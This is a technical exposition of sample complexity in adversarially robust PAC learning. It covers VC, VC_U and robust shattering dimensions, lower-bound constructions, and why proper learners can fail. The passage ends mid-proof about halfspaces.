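# Sample complexity of adversarially robust PAC learning and the dimensions that control it

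## What must a robust learner achieve, and how is its need for examples counted?

Adversarially robust PAC learning is the part of statistical learning theory that studies classifiers that must correctly label both a new input and every altered version of it that an adversary may substitute. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples. Familiar ones come from image recognition, where noise too faint for a person to notice can change the label a neural network assigns to a picture. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) also describes small stickers on traffic signs that fool self-driving cars.

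In ordinary learning, with no adversary, the number of labelled examples a learner needs depends on one property of the set of candidate classifiers, its VC dimension, which measures how rich the set is. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that a finite VC dimension is still enough with an adversary, though their bound on the number of examples could grow exponentially with it. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, showed that when some candidate is perfectly robust, even the worst adversary raises the number of examples needed by at most a constant factor. Hanneke and Shaeiri also proved this without assuming a perfectly robust candidate.

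### Learning without an adversary

Leslie Valiant introduced the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework in 1984, building on work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis from the 1970s. In this framework, an unknown probability distribution D generates pairs (x, y). The instance x comes from an instance space X, such as all medical scans of a certain format, and the label y is +1 or -1. The learner receives m independent pairs from D and returns a classifier, a function from X to the two labels. The risk of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a fresh pair from D.

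The standard for the learner is the lowest risk in a hypothesis class H, which is fixed before any data arrive. H might contain every neural network of one architecture. The learner succeeds if its classifier's risk exceeds that lowest risk by at most ε. Because any training set can be unrepresentative by chance, the framework requires success only with probability at least 1-δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, for instance, at most one training set in a hundred may lead to a classifier whose risk is more than five percentage points above the lowest in H.

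The sample complexity is the smallest m at which some learner meets this requirement for every distribution D. The theory is therefore distribution-free, meaning that the learner does not know D and the bound must hold even for the hardest D. The sample complexity can be different when D is restricted to a single family, such as mixtures of two Gaussians.

In the realizable case, the lowest risk in H is 0, so the learner must get its own risk down to ε. In the agnostic case, the labels may be noisy or follow a rule outside H, so the lowest risk in H may be above 0, and the learner must get within ε of it.

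H shatters a set of points if its members can label those points in every possible way. The VC dimension d of H is the size of the largest set it shatters. On the real line, for example, a threshold classifier outputs +1 from some point t onwards and -1 before it. Thresholds shatter any single point, since its label depends on where t lies. They cannot shatter two points, because no threshold gives +1 to the left point and -1 to the right one, so d = 1. An interval classifier outputs +1 inside an interval and -1 outside. Intervals shatter any two points, since an interval can cover both, either one alone, or neither. They cannot shatter three points, because an interval that covers the outer two also covers the middle one, so d = 2.

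A class that cannot shatter large sets cannot label them in very many ways either. Sauer's lemma makes this exact. On any q points, a class of VC dimension d produces at most

C(q,0) + C(q,1) + ... + C(q,d)

different labellings, where C(q,j) is the number of ways to choose j points out of q. For q ≥ d ≥ 1 this sum is at most (eq/d)^d, with e Euler's number. Ten points have 1,024 conceivable labellings. Thresholds produce 11 of them and intervals 56, exactly the values of the sum for d = 1 and d = 2. The count grows like a power of q instead of like 2^q, and proofs in this field use that difference again and again. If a learner's mistakes on q points would require exponentially many labellings from H, then q cannot exceed a fixed multiple of d.

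### The classical rates

For ordinary learning the optimal sample complexity has long-sought and now settled answers, which Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, set out together with their history:

- realizable case: m of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε
- agnostic case: m of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε²

"Of order" means up to constant factors that do not depend on H, ε or δ. Both rates have matching lower bounds, so except for trivial classes, no learner of any kind can improve on them by more than a constant factor.

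The lower bounds come from two constructions. In the first, two hypotheses agree at one point and disagree at another, and D puts slightly more than ε of its mass on the second point and the rest on the first. With probability about (1-ε)^m, the second point never appears in the sample. The learner then has to guess its label, and a wrong guess gives a risk above ε. Keeping the probability of this below δ takes roughly ln(1/δ)/ε examples. The second construction gives the term with d and uses a shattered set of d points. D puts most of its mass on one of them and spreads a small multiple of ε evenly over the others. Since H allows any labels on these points, the sample gives no information about the label of a rare point that has not appeared. The sample must therefore include a fixed share of the rare points to bring the risk down to ε, which takes on the order of d/ε examples.

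Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, states that in the realizable case, for ε ≤ 1/8 and δ ≤ 1/100, every learner needs at least the larger of (d-1)/(32ε) and ((1-ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples. For d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, these numbers are about 28 and 456. The constant 32 is probably larger than necessary, but for a small class the demand for confidence can still matter more than the richness of H.

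In the agnostic case, noise makes the number of examples grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Choosing between two hypotheses whose risks differ by ε is like deciding whether a coin lands heads slightly more or slightly less than half the time, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. At ε = 0.01, the agnostic rate is a hundred times the realizable one.

The obvious learner is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which returns a member of H with the fewest mistakes on the sample. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, explain that ERM attains the optimal agnostic rate. In the realizable case, however, ERM and every other learner that must output a member of H incur an extra factor of log(1/ε) in the term with d for some classes. Hanneke removed this factor with a majority vote over classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the sample, so voting has a statistical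 advantage even in ordinary learning, though only a logarithmic one.

### An adversary at test time

Robust learning changes what counts as a mistake. Each x has a perturbation set U(x), the non-empty set of inputs that the adversary may present in place of x. For images a common choice is the set of all pictures in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount γ. The correct label remains y whichever member of U(x) the adversary picks. The robust loss of a classifier h on (x, y) is 1 if h mislabels at least one z in U(x), and 0 otherwise. The robust risk is the expected robust loss:

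R_U(h) = the probability, over (x, y) drawn from D, that h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x).

The threshold classifier with t = 0.5 outputs +1 at x = 0.55. If the true label is +1, the ordinary loss is 0. Suppose the adversary can move any number by up to 0.1, so that U(x) = [x-0.1, x+0.1]. Then U(0.55) is the interval from 0.45 to 0.65, and the classifier outputs -1 on the part below 0.5, so the robust loss is 1.

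The same example shows that data realizable in the ordinary sense can be agnostic in the robust sense. Let x be uniform on [0, 1], with true label +1 exactly when x ≥ 0.5. The threshold at 0.5 has ordinary risk 0, but its robust risk is 0.2 because the adversary can push every x between 0.4 and 0.6 across the boundary. No classifier, inside or outside H, has lower robust risk, because a positive and a negative example at most 0.2 apart share a perturbation, and a classifier cannot give that shared point both labels. If D instead put no mass between 0.4 and 0.6, the threshold at 0.5 would have robust risk 0, and the problem would be robustly realizable.

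Robust PAC learning uses the ordinary definitions with robust risk in place of ordinary risk. Montasser and colleagues define the robust sample complexity of a pair (H, U) as the smallest number of examples m for which there is a learner that, for every distribution D, has probability at least 1-δ of returning a classifier whose robust risk is within ε of the lowest robust risk in H. "Realizable" means that this lowest robust risk is 0.

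The adversary in this model acts only at test time, so the training sample consists of m unaltered draws from D. Tampering with the training data, known as poisoning, is a separate problem. The learner also knows U, so it can work out what the adversary could do to each training example. In the realizable case, it can infer from a single pair (x, y) that a perfectly robust hypothesis gives the label y to all of U(x). Robustness is thus a stricter requirement on the classifier, but it also makes each example more informative, and it is not obvious beforehand which effect is larger.

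When every U(x) is finite, k denotes an upper bound on the number of points in each U(x). No such k exists for a ball around x, and many results about balls depend instead on p, the number of coordinates of an input. The input dimension p is distinct from the VC dimension d. For example, thresholds and intervals are both defined on a line, where p = 1, but they have different values of d.

### What the learner may output

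Robust empirical risk minimization (RERM), the robust counterpart of ERM, returns a hypothesis in H with the fewest robust errors on the training sample. A robust error is an example for which the hypothesis mislabels at least one permitted perturbation. Adversarial training, the standard defence in practice, trains a neural network on the training examples and perturbed copies of them. Montasser treats it as a heuristic for carrying out RERM.

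RERM would succeed if robust risk on the sample were close to true robust risk for every h in H at once. Whether this holds depends on the robust loss class, which contains, for each h in H, the function that maps (x, y) to the robust loss of h. When U(x) contains only x, this class has the same VC dimension as H. For larger perturbation sets, its VC dimension can be far greater than d, and RERM, unlike ERM, can fail outright even when d = 1.

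A proper learner always outputs a member of H, as ERM and RERM do. An improper learner may output any classifier, usually a majority vote of several members of H. When H is the class of thresholds, a majority vote of three members is still in H, because it equals the middle threshold. But a majority vote of the intervals [0, 1], [0, 3] and [2, 3] answers +1 on [0, 1] and [2, 3] and -1 in between, which no single interval can do.

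Votes also involve the dual VC dimension d*, which is the VC dimension with the roles of points and hypotheses exchanged. It is the largest number of hypotheses h_1, ..., h_n such that, for every pattern of n labels, some point x receives exactly that pattern from them. For thresholds, d* = 1, because if h has the smaller t and g the larger, no point gets -1 from h and +1 from g. For intervals, d* = 2, because two overlapping intervals produce all four patterns, but three intervals cannot produce all eight. Three intervals have only six endpoints, so a point moving along the line meets at most seven patterns.

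d* matters for votes because a vote must be correct at every perturbation z, and the voters give some pattern of answers at each z. The fewer patterns there are, the fewer voters are needed to represent a large collection of hypotheses accurately at every point at once. Montasser's dissertation gives Patrick Assouad's general bound, d* < 2^(d+1), and notes that some classes attain this exponential size. With d = 10, d* can be as large as 2,047. Common classes have a much smaller d*. For halfspaces with boundary through the origin, the label is the sign of w·x. The weights w and the input x have symmetric roles in this product, so d* equals d.

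### Every perturbation set, or a given one

There are two ways to ask how many examples robust learning takes, and they have different answers.

The uniform question, which Hanneke and Shaeiri pose and settle, is whether a bound in terms of d alone holds for every perturbation set U. The learner is told U in advance and its algorithm may depend on U, but the number m must be the same for every U. The learner does not have to produce a single classifier that withstands all adversaries at once, which would be hopeless.

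Alternatively, one can fix a particular H and a particular U and ask for the sample complexity of that pair.

For the uniform question, the lower bounds follow from those for ordinary PAC learning. If U(x) = {x}, the adversary cannot change x, so robust loss equals ordinary loss. A bound that holds for every U must also hold for this one, so it cannot fall below the classical rates. Any uniform upper bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case, or (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic case, is therefore optimal up to constants.

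This reasoning fails for a given U, because U may be very different from {x}. Let X consist of 100 points, divided into ten blocks of ten, and let H contain every labelling of X, so that d = 100. Suppose the adversary may replace a point with any other in its block. A classifier is then robustly correct on an example only if it gives the whole block the right label. In the realizable case, one example fixes the label of its entire block, so the learner has to find ten labels instead of 100. The sample complexity is of order (10 + log(1/δ))/ε, and the VC dimension of H is ten times the 10 in this bound. If U(x) is all of X for every x, only constant hypotheses can be robustly correct on any example, so one example is enough for realizable learning, however large d is.

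So an upper bound in terms of d always applies to a given pair, but it may be far above the number of examples that pair needs. A more precise measure has to depend on U as well as H. Researchers have proposed several, including the VC-U dimension VC_U, the robust shattering dimension RS_U, and a dimension D_U that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro defined using a graph in 2022. Hanneke and Shaeiri list the optimal characterization for a fixed pair as an open problem.

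## How do the two robust versions of the VC dimension compare with the original?

The VC-U dimension and the robust shattering dimension are versions of the VC dimension in which H must label entire perturbation sets instead of single points. Montasser and colleagues introduced them in 2019 as dim_U× and dim_U. The names VC_U and RS_U come from Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*. Neither dimension can exceed d, and each gives a lower bound on the number of examples needed for a particular pair (H, U). However, both can be smaller than d by any amount, and VC_U can also be smaller than RS_U by any amount.

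### Two ways to shatter perturbation sets

H U-shatters the points x_1, ..., x_k if, for every choice of labels y_1, ..., y_k, some h in H satisfies

h(z) = y_i for every z in U(x_i) and every i.

VC_U is the largest k for which such points exist. It is 0 if no such point exists for k = 1, and infinite if such points exist for arbitrarily large k.

The perturbation sets of U-shattered points cannot overlap, because a shared point would need both labels whenever the two original points are labeled differently. When U(x) is a ball around x, VC_U is the largest number of points that H can shatter while giving each point's whole ball a single label. For example, let X be the interval [0, 1], let H contain every function from X to the two labels, and suppose the adversary can move a number by up to 0.1. Then d is infinite, since H shatters any finite set. But U-shattered points must lie more than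 0.2 apart. The points 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are far enough apart, but six points cannot fit in [0, 1] with that spacing, so VC_U = 5.

RS_U has a weaker requirement. Suppose a point z lies in the perturbation sets of two different centres, one that may occur in the data with label +1 and one that may occur with label -1. When a classifier receives z at test time, z alone does not determine which centre the adversary started from. This ambiguity is enough to make learning hard, even if neither centre could ever carry the opposite label.

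Formally, H robustly shatters the points z_1, ..., z_k if each z_i has two centres, a_i+ and a_i-, with z_i in both U(a_i+) and U(a_i-), and if, for every choice of labels, some h in H meets two conditions:

- h is +1 on all of U(a_i+) for every i with y_i = +1
- h is -1 on all of U(a_i-) for every i with y_i = -1.

RS_U is the largest k for which such points and centres exist. The definition does not constrain h on the rest of U(a_i-) when y_i = +1, or on the rest of U(a_i+) when y_i = -1.

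The three dimensions always satisfy

VC_U ≤ RS_U ≤ d.

For the left inequality, suppose H U-shatters x_1, ..., x_k. Set a_i+ = a_i- = x_i, and let z_i be any point of U(x_i). The conditions for robust shattering then hold, because for every combination of labels, some hypothesis in H gives each whole set U(x_i) its label. For the right inequality, suppose H robustly shatters z_1, ..., z_k, and choose any labels y_1, ..., y_k. The hypothesis h from the definition gives the label y_i to a whole perturbation set that contains z_i, so h(z_i) = y_i. Hence H shatters these points in the ordinary sense.

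If U(x) = {x}, all three dimensions equal d. In the earlier example with 100 points in ten blocks, d = 100 but VC_U = RS_U = 10. Two centres that share a perturbation must lie in the same block and so have the same perturbation set, which is why allowing a second centre does not make RS_U larger than VC_U.

### Blocks of three points

A small example separates VC_U from RS_U and RS_U from d. It adapts a construction from *Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022), which used it to show that a learner that knows U only at its training points can fail on a problem that requires no examples if the learner knows all of U.

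Let X consist of n blocks, each with three points a+, a- and z. Every hypothesis labels each a+ as +1 and each a- as -1, and H contains all 2^n labelings of the points z. Then d = n, because H shatters the n points z, and no shattered set can include an a+ or an a-, since H gives each of these only one label.

In the *shared* version of the example, the adversary can reach z from both of its neighbours:

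- U(a+) = {a+, z}
- U(a-) = {a-, z}
- U(z) = {a+, a-, z}

Here VC_U = 0. To U-shatter even one point, one hypothesis must label its entire perturbation set +1 and another must label it entirely -1. Every hypothesis labels a+ as +1 and a- as -1. U(a+) contains a+, so it is never entirely -1, and U(a-) contains a-, so it is never entirely +1. U(z) contains both, so its labels are always mixed.

Yet RS_U = n, because H robustly shatters the n points z, with a+ and a- from the same block as the two centres of each. For any choice of labels, H contains a hypothesis that gives these labels to the points z. This hypothesis is +1 on both members of U(a+) wherever the label is +1, and -1 on both members of U(a-) wherever the label is -1. So RS_U is at least n, and it cannot exceed d = n, which makes the triple (VC_U, RS_U, d) equal to (0, n, n).

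The *one-sided* version differs only in that U(a-) no longer contains z, so U(a-) = {a-}. The VC dimension is still n, because it does not depend on U. VC_U is still 0, because there is still no hypothesis that labels U(a-) entirely +1, and the other two sets are unchanged. RS_U is now 0 too. The only perturbation sets that any hypothesis labels entirely +1 are those of the points a+, and the only ones labelled entirely -1 are those of the points a-. No set of the first kind now intersects one of the second, so no point can have the two centres that robust shattering requires. The triple is (0, 0, n).

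These numbers are consistent with the sample complexity of each version. In the one-sided version, the learner can label every a+ and every z as +1 and every a- as -1 without seeing any data. This classifier is robustly correct on every example on which any member of H is, so it is optimal in both the realizable and the agnostic case, and the sample complexity is zero. In the shared version, no classifier can be robust at both a+ and a- of one block, because they share z. In the realizable case, the data can therefore contain at most one of them, and the learner has to find out which one for each block. H and its VC dimension are the same in both versions. Whether learning takes no examples or a number that grows with n depends only on whether z belongs to U(a-).

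### From shattered points to lower bounds

Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that every pair (H, U) needs a number of examples of at least the following order:

- realizable case: (RS_U + log(1/δ))/ε
- agnostic case: (RS_U + log(1/δ))/ε²

In the realizable case, the proof gives each shared block i a random secret label y_i. The data contain only the example (a_i+, +1) from block i if y_i = +1, and only (a_i-, -1) if y_i = -1. The distribution D puts mass 1-8ε on block 1 and spreads the remaining 8ε evenly over the other n-1 blocks. D is realizable because the hypothesis that labels every z_i as y_i is robustly correct on all these examples.

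A sample of m examples contains 8εm examples from the rare blocks on average. If m is at most (n-1)/(32ε), this average is at most (n-1)/4. By Markov's inequality, the sample then contains at most (n-1)/2 rare examples with probability at least 1/2, and in that event at least half of the rare blocks are missing from it. The sample gives no information about y_i for a missing block i, but the learner's classifier must still give z_i some label. With probability 1/2 this label is wrong, and the adversary can then turn the example from block i into z_i and cause an error. The expected robust risk is at least

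(n-1)/2 × 8ε/(n-1) × 1/2 = 2ε.

The PAC requirement limits the probability that the robust risk exceeds ε, so we still need to turn the average risk into a probability. We can assume that the learner gets block 1 right, since this can only help it. Its robust risk is then at most 8ε, the total mass of the rare blocks. A quantity that is at most 8ε can average 2ε only if it exceeds ε with probability at least 1/7, since 1/7 × 8ε + 6/7 × ε = 2ε. Multiplying by the earlier factor of 1/2 shows that the learner fails with probability at least 1/14, averaged over the secret labels. For some fixed choice of labels, it therefore fails with probability at least 1/14, which is more than any δ ≤ 1/100 allows.

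With n = 101 blocks and ε = 0.01, a learner therefore needs more than 312 examples in the shared version and none in the one-sided version. The classical lower bound for ordinary learning is the same expression, (n-1)/(32ε), with d in place of n, but a different kind of distribution makes learning hard there. Every hypothesis in H has ordinary risk 0 on all the distributions in this proof, because they contain only points a+ and a-, which H always labels correctly. The difficulty comes entirely from the points z, which never occur in the data.

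The argument also works for any pair (H, U) if we replace the blocks with robustly shattered points and their centres. It uses only that, for each secret pattern, some h in H is robustly correct, and that each z_i lies in the perturbation sets of both its possible centres.

The log(1/δ) term comes from the same construction as in ordinary learning, with two blocks replacing the two points. This construction requires two robustly shattered points, so the term can disappear when RS_U is below 2, as it does for the one-sided blocks.

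In the agnostic case, both centres of each block occur, each with its own label. The more common centre has probability (1+α)/(2n) and the other (1-α)/(2n). Any classifier gives z_i only one label, so it makes a robust error on at least one of the two centres. The best hypothesis in H makes this error on the rarer centre in every block, so its robust risk is (1-α)/2. Erring on the more common centre instead adds α/n per block. With α = 8ε, a learner that does this in more than an eighth of the blocks has an excess robust risk above ε. Choosing correctly in one block is the coin problem behind the classical agnostic rate, so it takes on the order of 1/ε² examples from that block, or n/ε² for all n blocks.

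### Infinite classes that are easy to learn

A finite VC dimension is not necessary for robust learning, since RS_U can be much smaller than d. The most extreme case is again the class of all functions with U(x) = X for every x, now on an infinite X. Its VC dimension is infinite, but all perturbation sets are identical, so VC_U = RS_U = 1, and one example is still enough in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, the learner needs on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples to estimate which label is more common.

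Montasser and colleagues gave a more natural case in 2022. The inputs have infinitely many features, and H is the set of halfspaces with boundary through the origin. The adversary may change every feature except the first r, by any amount. A halfspace that gives weight to a changeable feature is never robust, because the adversary can push the weighted sum to either side of zero. The remaining halfspaces use only the r fixed features and behave like an ordinary class of VC dimension r. So VC_U = RS_U = r while d is infinite, and the learner can discard all but the first r features and apply an ordinary algorithm.

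### Halfspaces with a margin

Now suppose the inputs lie in the unit ball of a p-dimensional space, and the adversary can move an input by Euclidean distance up to γ < 1. H again contains the halfspaces with boundary through the origin, so d = p. The halfspace with unit normal vector w is constant on the ball of radius γ around x only if x lies at least γ away from the boundary, that is, |w·x| ≥ γ.

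VC_U then has a bound that does not involve p. If H U-shatters x_1, ..., x_k, then for every choice of labels there is a w with y_i(w·x_i) ≥ γ for all i. Adding up these k inequalities gives

w·(y_1x_1 + ... + y_kx_k) ≥ kγ,

so the vector in brackets has length at least kγ for every choice of labels. For random labels, however, its squared length is on average the sum of the squared lengths of the x_i, which is at most k. Hence k²γ² ≤ k, or k ≤ 1/γ². In the other direction, k perpendicular vectors of length 1 allow a margin of 1/√k for every choice of labels, so VC_U comes within one of this bound if the space has enough dimensions. Boundaries that need not pass through the origin raise d to p+1, but the bound on VC_U remains of order 1/γ².

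For γ = 0.1, VC_U is thus at most 100, even if the inputs have a million coordinates. As Montasser and colleagues noted in 2019, VC_U agrees in this case with the fat-shattering dimension, a standard measure of richness for classifiers that must separate the data with a gap. The fat-shattering dimension is the reason large-margin classifiers can work with few examples in very high dimensions. Attias and colleagues generalised this to all pairs (H, U). If the distribution is robustly realizable, about VC_U/ε examples are enough to reach an *ordinary* risk of ε, up to logarithmic factors and the usual term for δ.

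Montasser and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that learning with a margin assumes that the best hypothesis is robust but still measures the learner's result by its errors on unperturbed examples. The saving largely disappears for robust risk, because RS_U is at least p-1 for these halfspaces, as the following construction shows.

Let v and e_1, ..., e_{p-1} be perpendicular vectors of length 1. Set z_i = c e_i with c = √(1-γ²), and let the two centres be z_i + γv and z_i - γv. Both have length 1 and lie exactly γ from z_i, so z_i is in both perturbation sets. The boundary perpendicular to v passes through all the points z_i and just touches both balls. For any choice of labels, a slight tilt is enough to move the boundary off the balls that matter. Write k = p-1 and take

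w = αv + (β/√k)(y_1e_1 + ... + y_ke_k), with α² + β² = 1.

The tilt increases the margin at the centre for y_i by βc/√k, while the smaller weight on v reduces it by (1-α)γ ≤ β²γ. For small enough β, the increase is larger than the reduction, so the margin exceeds γ and w is constant on the whole ball. H therefore robustly shatters all p-1 points.

The lower bound above means that robust learning of these halfspaces takes on the order of p/ε examples, however large the margin γ is within the unit ball. With a million coordinates and γ = 0.1, this is about a million divided by ε, up to a constant, compared with about a hundred divided by ε for ordinary risk. The difference arises because the adversary's reach is exactly γ. The boundary perpendicular to v classifies all the examples in the construction correctly without any training, and it would be robust if the reach were even slightly smaller.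 At a reach of exactly γ, whether a classifier with this boundary is robust depends on the labels of the touching points.

### Small VC_U without learnability

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues used touching balls to show that a small VC_U does not guarantee robust learnability. The construction in their Proposition 9 in effect consists of infinitely many shared blocks, where U(x) is the ball of radius γ around x. The balls come in disjoint pairs, and the two balls in each pair touch at a single point. Apart from the touching points, every hypothesis labels one ball of each pair +1, the other -1, and the rest of the space +1. H contains every combination of labels at the touching points. The printed definition swaps the two labels in one case, and Attias and colleagues repeat the swap, but the argument after the definition requires the version given here.

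In this example VC_U = 0, because a ball of radius γ can be labelled entirely -1 only if it is one of the negative balls, and no hypothesis labels those entirely +1. But the touching points are robustly shattered with the centres of their two balls, so RS_U is infinite. By the lower bound, no finite number of examples is enough, even in the realizable case. The VC dimension must also be infinite.

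### What is necessary and what is sufficient

The examples give the following values. The last column refers to the realizable case.

| Hypotheses and perturbations | VC_U | RS_U | d | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n shared blocks | 0 | n | n | order (n + log(1/δ))/ε |
| n one-sided blocks | 0 | 0 | n | none |
| All functions, U(x) = X | 1 | 1 | infinite | one |
| Halfspaces, all but r features changeable | r | r | infinite | order (r + log(1/δ))/ε |
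| Halfspaces in p dimensions, balls of radius γ | at most 1/γ² | p-1 or p | p | order (p + log(1/δ))/ε |
| Infinitely many pairs of touching balls | 0 | infinite | infinite | no finite number |

A finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. A finite VC_U is necessary but not sufficient. In the realizable case, VC_U determines how many of the examples need labels, up to logarithmic factors. A finite RS_U is also necessary, but nobody has shown whether it is sufficient, and Montasser and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that it is not.

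For a given pair, the sample complexity in the realizable case lies between RS_U/ε and an upper bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε, which Hanneke and Shaeiri proved for every U. When RS_U is within a constant factor of d, as for the shared blocks and for halfspaces with Euclidean balls, the two bounds match and the VC dimension gives the right sample complexity for that pair. When RS_U is much smaller than d, the bounds don't determine where between them the sample complexity lies.

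## When can a learner that must choose from the class succeed?

The upper bound of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε holds for learners that may output any classifier. Adversarial training and most other methods used in practice are proper learners, which return a member of H, such as a neural network of a fixed architecture. A finite VC dimension does not guarantee that a proper learner can succeed. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues constructed a class with d = 1 on which every proper learner fails, however many examples it receives. Proper learning still works for halfspaces and for perturbation sets of limited size, and weaker notions of robustness make it possible or nearly possible for many more classes.

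### Uniform convergence of robust risks

The usual argument for RERM relies on uniform convergence, which means that the robust error rate on the sample is within ε/2 of the robust risk for every h in H at once. Let g be the hypothesis that RERM returns and h* the one in H with the lowest robust risk. The robust risk of g is at most ε/2 above its robust error rate on the sample. Since RERM minimizes this error rate, the rate for g is no higher than the rate for h*, which is at most ε/2 above the robust risk of h*. The robust risk of g is therefore within ε of the robust risk of h*.

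Uniform convergence holds whenever the robust loss class has finite VC dimension v, because Sauer's lemma limits the number of patterns of robust errors that H can make on a sample, just as it limits the number of label patterns in ordinary learning. RERM needs on the order of (v + log(1/δ))/ε² examples in the agnostic case and, up to logarithmic factors, (v + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable case.

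In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) named v the adversarial VC dimension and replaced each h with a corrupted version that has three possible outputs. At x, the corrupted version outputs +1 or -1 if h gives all of U(x) that label, and otherwise a third value that always counts as wrong. Learning H robustly is then the same as learning the corrupted hypotheses with no adversary.

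Corruption can make a class poorer or much richer. It makes the class poorer when H contains all functions and U(x) = X. Only the two constant hypotheses then ever output a label after corruption, so v = 1 although d is infinite.

### Four hypotheses with separate mistakes

Let x_1, ..., x_m be points whose perturbation sets U(x_i) do not overlap. Montasser and colleagues define one hypothesis h_b for each string b of m bits. For each i with b_i = 1, h_b outputs -1 at a single point of U(x_i), and it outputs +1 everywhere else. No two hypotheses output -1 at the same point, and none outputs -1 at any of the centres x_i.

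For m = 2 there are four hypotheses. Let U(x_1) contain x_1, e_1 and f_1, and let U(x_2) contain x_2, e_2 and f_2. The table gives each hypothesis's labels and its robust losses on the examples (x_1, +1) and (x_2, +1).

| | x_1 | e_1 | f_1 | x_2 | e_2 | f_2 | Loss on x_1 | Loss on x_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h_00 | + | + | + | + | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| h_10 | + | - | + | + | + | + | 1 | 0 |
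| h_01 | + | + | + | + | - | + | 0 | 1 |
| h_11 | + | + | - | + | + | - | 1 | 1 |

H cannot shatter any two points of this table, so d = 1. Every hypothesis labels the centres x_1 and x_2 as +1, so no pair containing a centre can be shattered. The points f_1 and f_2 always have the same label. In any other pair, such as e_1 and e_2, the points are negative in different rows, so no hypothesis labels both negative. But the last two columns contain all four patterns, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples.

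The same argument works for every m and gives a class with d = 1 and v at least m. Each U(x_i) must contain 2^(m-1) different negative points, one for each hypothesis that fails at x_i. A ball in Euclidean space can contain any number of such points.

### Why every proper learner fails

A proper learner can still succeed when the loss class is rich. In the table, it can return h_00, which is never wrong on these examples. To rule this out, Montasser and colleagues start from 3m points and keep only the hypotheses that fail at exactly m of them. The distribution D is uniform over 2m of the 3m points, all with label +1. The problem is realizable because one hypothesis in the class fails only at the m points that D leaves out, and the learner has to find out which points those are.

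With m = 1 there are three points and three hypotheses, each of which fails at a different point. D is uniform over two of the points, and the learner receives one example, say x_1. It should avoid the hypothesis that fails at x_1. But D's other point is equally likely to be x_2 or x_3, so the learner cannot tell which of the two remaining hypotheses fails there. It chooses wrongly half the time, and then its robust risk is 1/2. On average the risk is at least 1/4.

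The same average holds for larger m. If every choice of the 2m points is equally likely beforehand, then after m examples, any point that has not appeared belongs to D with probability at least 1/2. The learner's hypothesis fails at m points, so on average at least m/2 of its failures lie in D, and each has mass 1/(2m). Therefore, for at least one D, the learner's average robust risk is at least 1/4. For that D, the robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, because otherwise the average would be less than 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 1/8 = 1/4.

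For any fixed m, a larger sample would solve this problem, because the learner would eventually see all 2m points. Montasser and colleagues rule this out by joining the classes for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each on a separate set of 3m centres. A hypothesis from one class outputs -1 at the centres of all the others, so it is useless there, and the joint class still has d = 1. For any sample size m and any proper learner, meaning RERM or any other rule that outputs a member of H, some distribution on the m-th set of centres gives the learner a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

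The majority vote of any three hypotheses from the class for one m has robust risk 0 on every distribution above. No two of the hypotheses share a negative point, so at each point near the centres at most one of them outputs -1, and the majority outputs +1. In the table, h_10, h_01 and h_11 each fail somewhere, but their majority is h_00. In the class with exactly m failures per hypothesis, H does not contain the majority classifier.

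An improper learner needs no examples here, as with the one-sided blocks. No hypothesis labels an entire ball -1, so the constant classifier +1 is robustly correct wherever any member of H is. No finite number of examples is enough for a proper learner. VC_U and RS_U are both 0 for this class, so neither reflects the gap between proper and improper learning.

### A large loss class that does little harm

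The failures in this construction are chosen by hand, but Cullina and colleagues found a large v in a simpler class. Instances are points with p whole-number coordinates, and each hypothesis is +1 at one point and -1 everywhere else. No hypothesis labels two points +1, so d = 1. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to 1. For each i from 1 to p, let x_i be the point whose i-th coordinate is -1 and whose other coordinates are all +1, and label it -1. A hypothesis whose positive point has only zeros and ones as coordinates fails at x_i exactly when the i-th coordinate of that positive point is 0. All 2^p patterns of failure on x_1, ..., x_p therefore occur, so v is at least p.

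RERM can suffer from this. If D is uniform over x_1, ..., x_p, a hypothesis may fit the sample perfectly and fail at every x_i not in the sample, so RERM may need on the order of p examples if it chooses badly among the minimizers. A different proper learner needs no examples. It lists at least 1/(εδ) points so far apart that the adversary cannot reach two of them from one instance, and picks its hypothesis's positive point at random from the list. On average, the adversary can reach that point from at most a share εδ of D, so this share exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Positive examples make no difference, because every hypothesis fails on all of them.

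A large v shows that uniform convergence is slow, and RERM may be slow too, but it does not by itself rule out proper learning. The class of Montasser and colleagues is harder because every hypothesis must fail at a fixed share of the centres, and these failures are harmless only in one place, which the learner cannot find.

### Halfspaces keep their VC dimension

Cullina and colleagues proved that v is at most d for halfspaces, for perturbations of bounded size in any norm. For the proof, we can write a halfspace as the sign of w·x - b, scaled so that an adversary with reach γ can change w·x by at most γ. The halfspace is then robustly correct on (x, y) when its margin y(w·x - b) is greater than γ.

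For n fixed examples, the margins s_1, ..., s_n are linear functions of the p+1 numbers in w and b. If n = p+2, there must be coefficients a_1, ..., a_n, not all zero, such that

a_1 s_1 + ... + a_n s_n = 0

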